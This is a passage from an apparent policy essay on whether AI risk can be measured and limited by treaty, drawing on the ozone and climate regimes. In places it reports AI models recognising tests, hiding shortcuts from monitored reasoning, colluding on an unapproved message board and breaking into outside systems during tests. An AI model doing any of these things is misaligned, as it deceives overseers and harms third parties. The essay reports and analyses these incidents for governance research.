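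States would also have to decide when it was safe to raise the limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that AI would keep improving under a fixed limit, and considers several conditions for raising it. Waiting a set number of years is easy to verify but may have little to do with whether AI has become safer. An expert council's judgement could be more accurate, but governments might not accept it. Finke recommends a fixed initial period in which a new organisation would work out the conditions for continuing development safely.

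Others would use compute to identify models that need closer scrutiny, rather than as a ceiling. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends it as one of the best available ways to do this. The European Union already requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but still lets them train and sell the models. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty in which a compute threshold would trigger audits by national AI safety institutes, which could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable.

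If compute is used as a filter to select models for audit, it does not have to track danger very closely, because when a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer only has to undergo an audit. A dangerous model below the threshold would still escape attention. Auditors would also need tests of what a model can do and some agreement on which results are unacceptable. Governments can enforce a ceiling on compute, like the limits on CFCs, without measuring the danger itself. A filter is fairer to developers of harmless models, but it makes the treaty depend on measuring danger, which using compute was supposed to avoid.

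### Inspections that reveal too much

Even if inspectors could verify a limit, governments might refuse to let them in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this problem has prevented many arms agreements. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their own side gains a military advantage. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, so rivals keep arming even though a deal would benefit both.

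After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman conclude that it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and that it was not hiding banned weapons. In the negotiations that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The two sides agreed to more limited inspections. At one Soviet missile factory, the Americans planned to use a sensor that could recognise a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

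Inspecting AI could expose training code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets, as well as any military systems run in the same data centre. Scher and colleagues would keep the inspected material on site and log everyone who saw it, but an inspector could still remember a good idea. If that idea helped a rival train better models with the same compute, the inspection would have weakened the limit. Gan's model includes only the resources that monitoring uses, so if secrecy matters as much as Coe and Vaynman think, an agreement could become unworkable sooner than in his example.

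Some researchers are looking for an equivalent of the missile sensor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of the data that passes between a data centre's computers and the outside world, without requiring either side to trust the other's processors. The method would help check declared computers but could not find undeclared ones. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep spies out. The United States reportedly gathered intelligence through the UN inspections in Iraq.

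The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why the problem is worse for some technologies. Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones, and they might see more unrelated secrets when armed forces and the economy use it widely. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, so in the 1920s governments could verify naval limits with ordinary intelligence. Civilian and military nuclear programmes use much of the same equipment, but they are fairly isolated from the rest of the armed forces and the economy, so states could accept close inspection.

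AI is difficult on both counts. Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, along with cyber weapons and modern space systems. They recommend agreements on how states use these technologies, although other states could then respond to a violation only after it had done damage.

Their argument applies more strongly to a ban on military AI than to a limit on training compute. If the same limit covers every model, inspectors don't need to know whether a model is for military or civilian use. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about the years between the world wars, when a ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to verify than a ban on tanks alone. But that ban would have sacrificed the civilian benefits of cars and lorries, just as a low limit on all training would sacrifice useful AI. The training limit would also leave the second difficulty in place, because inspectors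 would still be looking inside data centres that do many other kinds of work.

Political circumstances also affect how much inspection rivals will accept. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic changes, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. Rivals that had expected each other to cheat may then risk an agreement with intensive verification, while those that had relied on informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring.

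### Trading permits to compute

Christoph proposes tradable permits modelled on the EU's emissions trading system. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs and issue permits that developers could buy and sell. Independent evaluators would assign each developer a risk multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.5, the run in the earlier example would need permits for 3.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and with a multiplier of 2 it would need four times as many. Developers would therefore save money by making their models safer. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating, and revenue from permit sales could pay for auditors in poorer countries.

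The EU issued too many permits at first and their price collapsed, but regulators later tightened the cap. Christoph concludes that an imperfect price is better than none, provided there is a measurable unit and complying is easier than cheating.

Carbon trading works because a tonne of CO2 causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, so companies can cut emissions wherever that is cheapest. Compute is different if the main danger comes from a single very capable model. Ten training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP need as many permits as one run of 10²⁵, but the large run may produce a more dangerous model, and the market would allow it if the developer could afford the permits. The risk multiplier is supposed to correct for this, but that again requires evaluators to measure the danger.

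*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes capping the compute that companies use for inference but not for training, on the grounds that limiting all computation would be too harsh on research. The proposal aims to make AI more efficient and sustainable, and would do little to stop a developer from training a dangerous model. It may suit diffuse risks better, since inference grows as more people use AI for more things. But the cap would count an operation the same whether a logging company used the model to find timber or a hospital used it to read scans.

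## Can the danger from AI itself be measured?

A treaty that used compute only to select models for audit would still need a way to tell which of them are dangerous. There are four main candidates for a threat variable.

| Candidate | What people measure | Who measures it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Which tasks a model can complete | Developers, government institutes, independent testers | Whether the ability will lead to harm |
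| Risk estimates | Probability and size of a possible harm | Developers, risk modellers | Whether the estimates are right |
| Incident counts | Harms that somebody noticed and reported | Public databases, regulators | How many harms went unreported, and how much people used AI |
| Social indicators | Jobs, loneliness and similar conditions | Statistical offices, pollsters | How much of any change AI caused |

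### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known capability measure comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, mention a comparison between METR's chart and the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record. They also credit the chart with encouraging calls for a slowdown in AI development, including those by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders. The chart therefore already has some of the political influence that people hope a threat variable will have.

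METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks against the clock and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has each model try the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model has at least an 80% chance only on tasks that take a human up to about 71 minutes.

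In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. On METR's new, harder tasks, public models reached up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If that growth continued for as long as governments took to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol, the time horizon would grow about 300-fold.

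A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the same tasks several times faster. The horizon also doesn't apply to every kind of job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the people METR timed were like new hires who had never seen the project before. Succeeding "half the time" is an average across tasks, and results vary widely from one task to another. When GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

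Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, the way one degree Celsius is the same increase anywhere on the thermometer. When Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, they found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two look identical on the chart because both are tenfold increases.

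### Why better models are harder to measure

The full title of the November report says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A test can rank models only while they still fail parts of it. METR's older test had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and by early 2026 the best models were near the limit of what they could measure.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the American company Anthropic. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the latest doubling time, progress from the low end of that interval to the high end would take 13 months.

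METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much a few tasks could affect a model's estimated time horizon. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that were publicly available cut one model's estimate from 12 hours to just over 7. When METR's analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. It fell even though the model was now credited with more passes, because a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and stretched it towards longer tasks.

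Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR added harder tasks for its November report, but the human times for them are mostly estimates, as Faisal (2026) notes in the news article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (the title overstates METR's figure of 27 hours). METR compared earlier estimates with actual human times and concluded that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length.

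The trend is more reliable than any single point on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in those estimates could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Estimates of CFC-11 emissions were likewise more reliable for changes than for levels. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

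A government can therefore get a good answer about whether AI is advancing quickly. A treaty that banned models with a horizon above 24 hours would be harder to apply, because a model measured at 24 hours might have a true horizon anywhere between 10 and 55 hours.

METR's main figures also cover only tasks with checkable answers. According to Faisal, when METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough, although those from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came close. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the standard. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that faster progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically, which makes it easy to train models.

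Naam (2026), an author and investor, thinks this makes METR's famous chart misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. By Faisal's account of these figures, models reach an 80% success rate only on real tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The comparison is rough, because Naam had to convert scores from a different index into time horizons, and some of the tasks that employees give a model may be impossible for anyone. But OpenAI says its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, so the gap is unlikely to come only from the conversion.

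### From what a model can do to what it will cause

Suppose that a hundred criminal groups attempt a certain kind of cyberattack each year, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs $50 million.

expected damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success = 100 × 0.02 × $50 million = $100 million a year

A new model that raises the chance of success to 10% increases the expected damage to $500 million. If it also draws in 300 more groups, the damage rises to $2 billion. But if defenders use the same model to repair their systems first, the chance of success might fall to 1%, and the original hundred groups would do only $50 million of damage. The expected damage varies 40-fold across these cases, even though the model's capability is the same in each.

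The danger from AI also depends on how a model tends to use its capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls these tendencies *propensities* and distinguishes them from the capabilities themselves. When Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, for instance, the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) attributed the break-ins partly to recklessness, which a test of hacking skill alone would not measure. The Singapore document adds that current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability. Success proves that a model can do something, but a model that fails may only have been given poor instructions or the wrong tools.

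AI companies nevertheless build most of their safety rules around capabilities. Once a model's capabilities reach a set threshold, it must have certain protections. In OpenAI's framework, a "High" capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a "Critical" one could open an entirely new route. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that companies choose which dangers to track before working out how the harm would happen. It argues that they should explicitly estimate the probability and size of each harm.

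*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how researchers might measure the danger from AI. They would write out a plausible path from a model's ability to a concrete harm, split it into measurable steps, and put a number on each one, much as in the cyberattack example. Governments could then set and enforce a *risk threshold*, such as $1 billion of expected damage a year. They could also check the estimates against actual damage. If the calculation implies a tenfold rise and actual damage doesn't change, somebody should review the calculation.

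That check works for fraud or cyberattacks, which happen every year, but it works badly for catastrophes. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, there is a 99% chance. After ten years without a disaster, we would therefore still have little evidence about which estimate is right, even though one is ten times the other.

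Estimates like these can still help identify where two governments disagree. The governments might accept the same figure for what a model can do and differ only over how many people would misuse it. But some of the most important numbers for AI would have to come from expert judgement, whereas the ozone negotiators could start from chemistry and studies of skin cancer.

### Tests that change what they measure

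An AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, whereas ozone absorbs ultraviolet light in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. The model's developer may also have trained it to do well on that test.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. The article's general point is Goodhart's law: once people use a measure as a target, it stops being a good measure. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that parts of several standard tests had accidentally got into the training data, so a high score on those tests may show only that the model has seen the questions.

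Developers do not normally update a finished model during an evaluation, so the article overstates the case when it describes models as adapting to a test while they take it. The adaptation usually happens earlier, in training, or the model detects signs that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. A model can recognise a test without anyone having planned the deception, which makes this harder to prevent than Volkswagen's fraud.

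Google described a small example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An inspector who counted only the shortcuts that the model mentioned would have concluded that its behaviour had improved much more than it had. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

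Testers can reduce these problems. METR keeps most of its tasks private and looks for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a passing score without properly doing the task. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* recommends using several measures that are hard to satisfy all at once, and giving every major test an expiry date after which someone has to show that it still works. An expiry date would be awkward in a treaty, because each renewal would reopen an argument about what counts as dangerous. The Montreal Protocol did require regular scientific reviews, but its reviewers were assessing chemicals, which cannot learn to pass a test.

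Testers also depend on the companies they test, unlike the scientists who detected the illegal CFC-11. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company let it see internal evidence but kept the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers advance faster. That fear is reasonable, and it reflects the same conflict between inspection and secrecy that has prevented arms agreements. A rival government would have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

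### Incidents per what?

Counting actual harm avoids the problem of predicting it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that lists thousands of AI incidents, from crashes to deepfakes (fake images, audio or video of real people). Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that such a count means little without the number of occasions on which harm could have happened. The relationship is roughly

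reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

If reports of harm double in a year while use triples and people become one and a half times as likely to report a harm, harms per use have fallen by more than half. If use and the likelihood of reporting had not changed, the same doubling would mean that AI had become twice as dangerous.

Self-driving cars are the exception, because regulators know how many crashes the cars have and how many miles they drive, and can compare crashes per million miles between companies or from one year to the next. There is no register of how many deepfakes people make, and no agreement on whether to count files, viewers or opportunities for fraud. Nearly every large American company uses software to screen job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI affects.

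In health care, the rate of bad outcomes depends on the choice of denominator. Suppose a hospital records 10 bad outcomes among 1,000 patients whose care involved AI. Doctors made 5,000 decisions with its help, and the software produced 100,000 predictions and warnings, most of which nobody looked at. The rate of bad outcomes is 1% per patient, 0.2% per decision or 0.01% per output. A company selling the software would presumably prefer the last figure. Santoro thinks decisions could be counted with better record-keeping, but none of these rates would show that AI had caused the bad outcomes. Showing that would require comparing these patients with similar patients treated without AI.

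A count can be informative without a denominator, so Santoro goes too far in calling such counts "uninterpretable". If crashes per mile fell by half while self-driving cars covered ten times as many miles, the cars would be safer but there would be five times as many crashes. A car buyer needs the rate, but a government deciding whether a danger has grown large enough for a treaty may care more about the total. Damage to the ozone layer, for example, depends on all the chlorine in the stratosphere, not the amount per refrigerator. Present databases give neither the rate nor the total. They list only the incidents that somebody noticed, connected with AI and reported, often because a newspaper had covered them.

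### One and a half million missing jobs

Many diffuse harms never appear in an incident database because there is no identifiable event to record. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The two organizations mention AI as a possible cause. Analysts have to draw a trend from employment records, measure the gap and then explain it before they can suggest such a cause.

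The trend is a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. In an imaginary economy with 50 million white-collar jobs, growth of 1.5% a year would give 54.7 million jobs after six years, while growth of 1% would give 53.1 million. Changing the assumed growth rate by half a percentage point therefore changes the number of missing jobs by 1.6 million, which is more than the whole American estimate. Starting the trend in a boom will also produce a higher estimate of missing jobs than starting it in a recession.

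White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, a part of the finding that doesn't depend on a trend line. The rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, so a general recession is an unlikely explanation, and the cause seems to be specific to office work.

AI is only one possible cause of the decline. Companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and may have needed fewer people afterwards. Interest rates rose sharply, which hurt technology and finance more than hospitals. Remote work made it easier to move some jobs abroad. The timing also counts against AI as an explanation for the start of the decline, because ChatGPT was less than five months old in April 2023. AI could still account for a growing share of the gap since then.

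Researchers could test whether AI destroys jobs by comparing occupations where it does much of the work with those where it does little, or firms that adopted it early with similar firms that waited. But early adopters often differ in other ways, such as being better managed. They may also take customers from the firms that waited, which then cut jobs. Because those losses occur at firms without AI, the comparison would make AI look harmless.

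The report attributes the gap to people who were never hired, not to layoffs, which makes individual cases almost impossible to find. Someone who loses a job to software may know it and can complain, but someone who would have applied for a job that was never advertised doesn't know they missed it. There is no equivalent of chlorine monoxide to show that AI was responsible in a particular office.

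Even a convincing estimate that AI accounted for, say, 600,000 of the missing jobs would leave open most of the questions a treaty has to settle. Firms use several models, often through other companies' products, so nobody could divide the total among developers. An American firm's software might also replace accountants in Manila. Dimitrov thought governments needed to know about cross-border effects of this kind, but the American figures would leave out those lost jobs. Fewer office jobs would not necessarily be a harm if the workers found other jobs or the country became richer. As with the 2 °C goal, someone has to decide how much change is acceptable.

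### Do AI companions make people lonely?

One advantage of surveys is that researchers can ask people directly whether they use AI. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. According to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026), a third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

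This does not show that AI made them lonely. Lonely people may turn to AI for company, or something else, such as moving to a new city, could lead to both loneliness and AI use. Even if the companions help a little, their users could still be lonelier than everyone else, just as people who take painkillers are in more pain than people who don't. About 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so there is little sign that AI has replaced friends on a large scale.

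Following the same people for several years would show whether the loneliness or the AI came first. An experiment that gave AI companions to a randomly chosen half of the volunteers would be better. But diffuse effects are often small, and detecting small effects takes a lot of people. If AI raised the share of lonely people among 50 million young people from 20% to 21%, 500,000 more of them would be lonely, but an experiment would need about 26,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

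An experiment lasting a few months would also miss changes in how people live together. If most teenagers talk to AI in the evening, the ones who don't will have fewer friends to go out with. AI would make them lonelier even though they don't use it, so a comparison between users and non-users would understate the harm.

### Reasons to expect better measurement

None of these obstacles is permanent. The time horizon dates only from 2025, and outsiders have already found some of its faults by reanalysing METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian provide a checklist that would also help with other measures, including whether the tasks resemble real work and whether equal steps on the scale mean the same thing. Atmospheric science also made important corrections after the Montreal Protocol, because the models behind the treaty had failed to predict the ozone hole.

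Governments can also require companies to report information they would rather keep private. California already requires large developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). These laws will produce better counts of severe incidents but no figures for how much AI is used. Usage figures should be easier to obtain, since AI companies already record use to bill their customers. They could report how many requests they handled in broad categories, such as medical advice or recruitment, without publishing anyone's conversations. The categories would be rough, and the figures would omit models that people run on their own computers.

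The most independent evidence may come from data on outcomes, such as payroll records, hospital statistics and surveys of loneliness. Collecting these data doesn't require access to a model, and a model cannot improve the results by recognising a test. Outcome data have received less attention than tests of the models themselves. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* cites a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring of AI systems after release remained less developed than testing before release.

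Such figures are available only after some of the harm has happened, and they cannot measure a catastrophe that has not occurred. They are best suited to slow changes that reach some places before others. If one school district bans AI and a similar one nearby allows it, researchers can follow the pupils in both and see whether their friendships or reading diverge. The researchers also need figures from before the change, and districts without AI may soon be hard to find.

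## Which conditions from ozone and climate hold for AI?

The ozone negotiators had other advantages besides a chemical they could measure. The table shows whether eight conditions from the ozone and climate talks hold for two kinds of AI risk: those from training the most capable models, and diffuse risks such as lost jobs or loneliness.

| Condition | Ozone in 1987 | Climate | Training the most capable models | Diffuse AI risks |
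|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed harm across borders | Yes, though mostly forecast | Yes, but very uneven | In part | Rarely |
| Countable control variable with a stable link to harm | Yes | Yes, for fossil fuels | Countable, but the link shifts | None yet |
| Few producers | Yes | Few large fuel producers, billions of users | Yes, for now | Few model makers, countless users |
| Affordable substitutes | Expected within years | Cheap for electricity, less so elsewhere | No | Depends on the use |
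| Attribution to a state | Yes, from production records | Yes, from inventories | Yes, for large known sites | No |
| Penalty for staying out | Trade restrictions | Hardly any | None, though chips could provide one | None |
| Institution ready to act | UNEP | UN convention and IPCC | In part | Mostly national bodies |
| Time to revise | Decades | Decades | Perhaps months or a few years | Probably years |

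One condition can make up for another, so adding up the favourable entries would be misleading. The United States, for example, stood to gain so much from cutting CFCs that it hardly needed a penalty to make it join.

Inspectors could measure training compute as a control variable for AI, but the relationship between compute and danger keeps changing. How often people use AI would be a poor guide to diffuse harm.

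### Does AI already harm people in other countries?

Until 2026, harm from the most capable models was largely a forecast, as ozone loss over populated areas was in 1987. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

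Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered outside systems during tests. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository that programmers in any country could use. A Meta model also got into another company's systems, and Google's Gemini got into those of three companies, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

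Nobody seriously disputes that these break-ins happened, but they did not settle the main argument, which is about much more capable models that people might lose control of altogether. Delegates in Montreal accepted that more ultraviolet light would cause more skin cancer everywhere, but governments have not agreed that more capable AI will lead to catastrophe.

The diffuse harms of AI seem mostly domestic. A government can see its own unemployment figures and its pupils' test results, and it can keep chatbots out of its schools without other countries' agreement. It may have a different reason to cooperate, because a group of countries has more bargaining power over a foreign AI company than a small country has alone. Dimitrov's condition of cross-border harm may therefore matter less for these harms than it did for ozone.

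### Few producers, but no easy substitute

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has long worked on climate change, contrasts the billions of people who cause emissions with the handful of companies that develop the most advanced AI. It suggests that AI might therefore be easier to tackle. The comparison is a little unfair to climate policy, since a few dozen companies produce half of the world's fossil carbon. AI's advantage may also be temporary. CFCs had to be made in factories, but once a developer publishes a model's weights (the parameters it learned in training), anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

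A refrigerator cools as well with HFC-134a as with CFC-12, but the usual substitute for a more capable AI model is a less capable one, which lacks the new abilities people want. Fossil fuels made much of the world rich, so the same essay understates their benefits when it argues that restraint is harder to justify with AI because nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. The more important difference is that solar panels now supply the same electricity as a coal plant, while nothing supplies the abilities of a powerful model without its dangers.

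An equally capable model that was reliably safe would be a true substitute. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explain in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that companies may invest too little in creating one because each pays the full cost of its safety work, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. They add that some safety research also makes AI more capable, so a government that shares it may strengthen a rival. The Multilateral Fund did not have this problem when it paid for new refrigerator factories.

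For diffuse risks, how easily users can give up AI depends on what they use it for. A school can go back to textbooks, but a law firm may lose clients if it stops using AI while its competitors continue.

A penalty for staying out would be easiest to base on chips, because companies in so few countries make them. A group that included the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could deny chips and cloud services to outsiders, which would be a serious threat to most countries. That threat would do little to bring in the United States itself. China already faces American restrictions on advanced chips, so the group would have less to withhold from it. The group could instead offer to lift those restrictions if China joined, but that would give China more of what the treaty was meant to limit.

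### Who would notice, and who would act?

Governments knew who was behind the 2026 break-ins largely because the companies disclosed them. If a developer kept quiet, investigators would have the usual difficulty tracing a cyberattack. The United States took seven months to formally blame North Korea for WannaCry, a ransomware attack that spread around the world in May 2017. A large training run is easier to attribute than an attack because it happens in a building on some state's territory.

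UNEP had been running ozone talks for five years by 1987. AI has several partial equivalents, including national AI safety institutes and an international network that compares their testing methods. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess existing research and report each year, but they are not allowed to prescribe policy or cover military AI. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

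Like the scientists who wrote the 1986 ozone assessment, the panel could settle disputed questions without inventing a new measurement. But its work is harder because much of the best evidence is inside companies and AI changes a great deal between annual reports. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that the UN can act quickly enough or override the wishes of powerful states.

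Many institutions deal with diffuse risks, including labour ministries, school inspectorates and health agencies, but they mostly work within one country and rarely negotiate treaties.

### How much time would there be to correct a mistake?

Under the Montreal Protocol, experts must review the evidence at least every four years. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 10,000-fold in four years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but even a few more doublings could make an AI treaty's original limits obsolete.

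An article in the magazine Resources calls AI "climate change on steroids" because both could do global and irreversible damage. According to the article, they differ mainly in timing, since the worst climate risks are decades or centuries away, while some experts expect catastrophic risks from AI within several years.

The article also uses the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even a small chance of climate catastrophe can justify a strong policy. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of causing a loss of $1 trillion, a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion and a 0.1% chance of causing $400 trillion. The expected losses are $100 billion, $200 billion and $400 billion. The least likely outcome contributes the most and is also the hardest to measure, so governments that wait for good measurements would be ignoring the largest part of the danger.

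This is a good reason to act under uncertainty, but it does little to help two governments agree on what to do. If one of them puts the chance of the worst outcome at 0.001% instead of 0.1%, its expected loss from that outcome falls from $400 billion to $4 billion.

Diffuse risks probably allow more time, because schools and firms take years to change how they work. But people who leave school without learning to write on their own cannot easily repeat their education.

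### Does restraint ever start to pay?

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that most shared problems become easier to solve as the damage grows, but that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not. AGI is AI as capable as people at most mental work. The essay ranks each player's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). In the case of fishing, racing ahead means overfishing.

| You | The other player | Fishing at first | Fishing in the long run | Race to build AGI |
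|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Race ahead | Holds back | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Race ahead | Races ahead | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hold back | Races ahead | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At first, a fishing fleet does best by taking more than its share. But overfishing eventually empties the sea, so a fleet that expects the others to hold back comes to prefer holding back too, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. According to the essay, this shift does not happen with AGI, because a lead in AI does not run out with use, the race may have only one round, and neither side can see how far ahead or how careless the other is.

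Visible damage leads to cooperation less reliably than the essay assumes. Fishing treaties have often had weak monitoring and enforcement, and the United States left the Paris Agreement while the effects of warming were becoming easier to see. By contrast, cutting CFCs was already worthwhile for the United States before anyone had confirmed a loss of ozone over its cities.

The essay also gives the best objection to its own argument, which is that the prize may not be real. A country that races ahead and loses control of its AI has not won anything. Suppose that a country values winning alone at 100, mutual restraint at 60 and losing control at −100. If *p* is its chance of keeping control, racing while its rival holds back is worth

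100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 100

This is more than 60 only if *p* is above 80%. A less confident country would rather hold back, as long as its rival does the same. Evidence that developers cannot reliably control their models could therefore turn the race into a coordination game, even if nobody knew how capable a model must be before the danger begins. But each country would need to know that its rival had drawn the same conclusion.

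The 2026 break-ins were evidence of this kind, because models did things that their developers had not intended. They do not seem to have been enough to make companies slow down. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more independent on the same day that company leaders signed a safety accord at the White House. Companies may have seen the break-ins as faults they could fix, or doubted that their competitors would slow down.

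Nuclear rivals reached some agreements even though the stakes were just as high. But according to the essay, each side could retaliate after an attack and detect many of the other's tests, while the loser of a race to superintelligence might have no way to strike back.

### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face attack, that rapid progress towards global rules may be possible only after a crisis. They think the United States has no reason to restrain its AI companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home. They argue that China cannot accept outside access to its companies' model weights and training. A crisis could make inaction worse for states than agreement and weaken the people who would normally block an agreement.

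Their precedents include the 2007–08 financial crisis, after which governments created the Financial Stability Board and tightened international rules on how much capital banks must hold. They want governments to prepare by drafting treaties, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable and giving AI safety institutes emergency powers.

*Notes from the other existential risk* describes climate campaigners placing similar hopes in disasters. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the floods in Pakistan in 2022 did not lead to changes in proportion to the problem. After the initial shock, competing explanations appear and the news moves on. In the Hugging Face case, some people stressed that the testers had deliberately switched off the model's guardrails. The essay follows the philosopher Roman Krznaric in arguing that rapid change requires ready ideas and a disruptive movement as well as a crisis. It says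 AI safety has plenty of ideas but still lacks a broad movement.

The break-ins influenced what governments and companies wrote. In the White House accord, companies promised to ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links this wording to the companies' disclosures. Leaders from more than a dozen countries also cited such incidents when they called for stronger oversight in September. The evidence of influence is more direct here than for the ozone hole, which the Montreal delegates reportedly never discussed.

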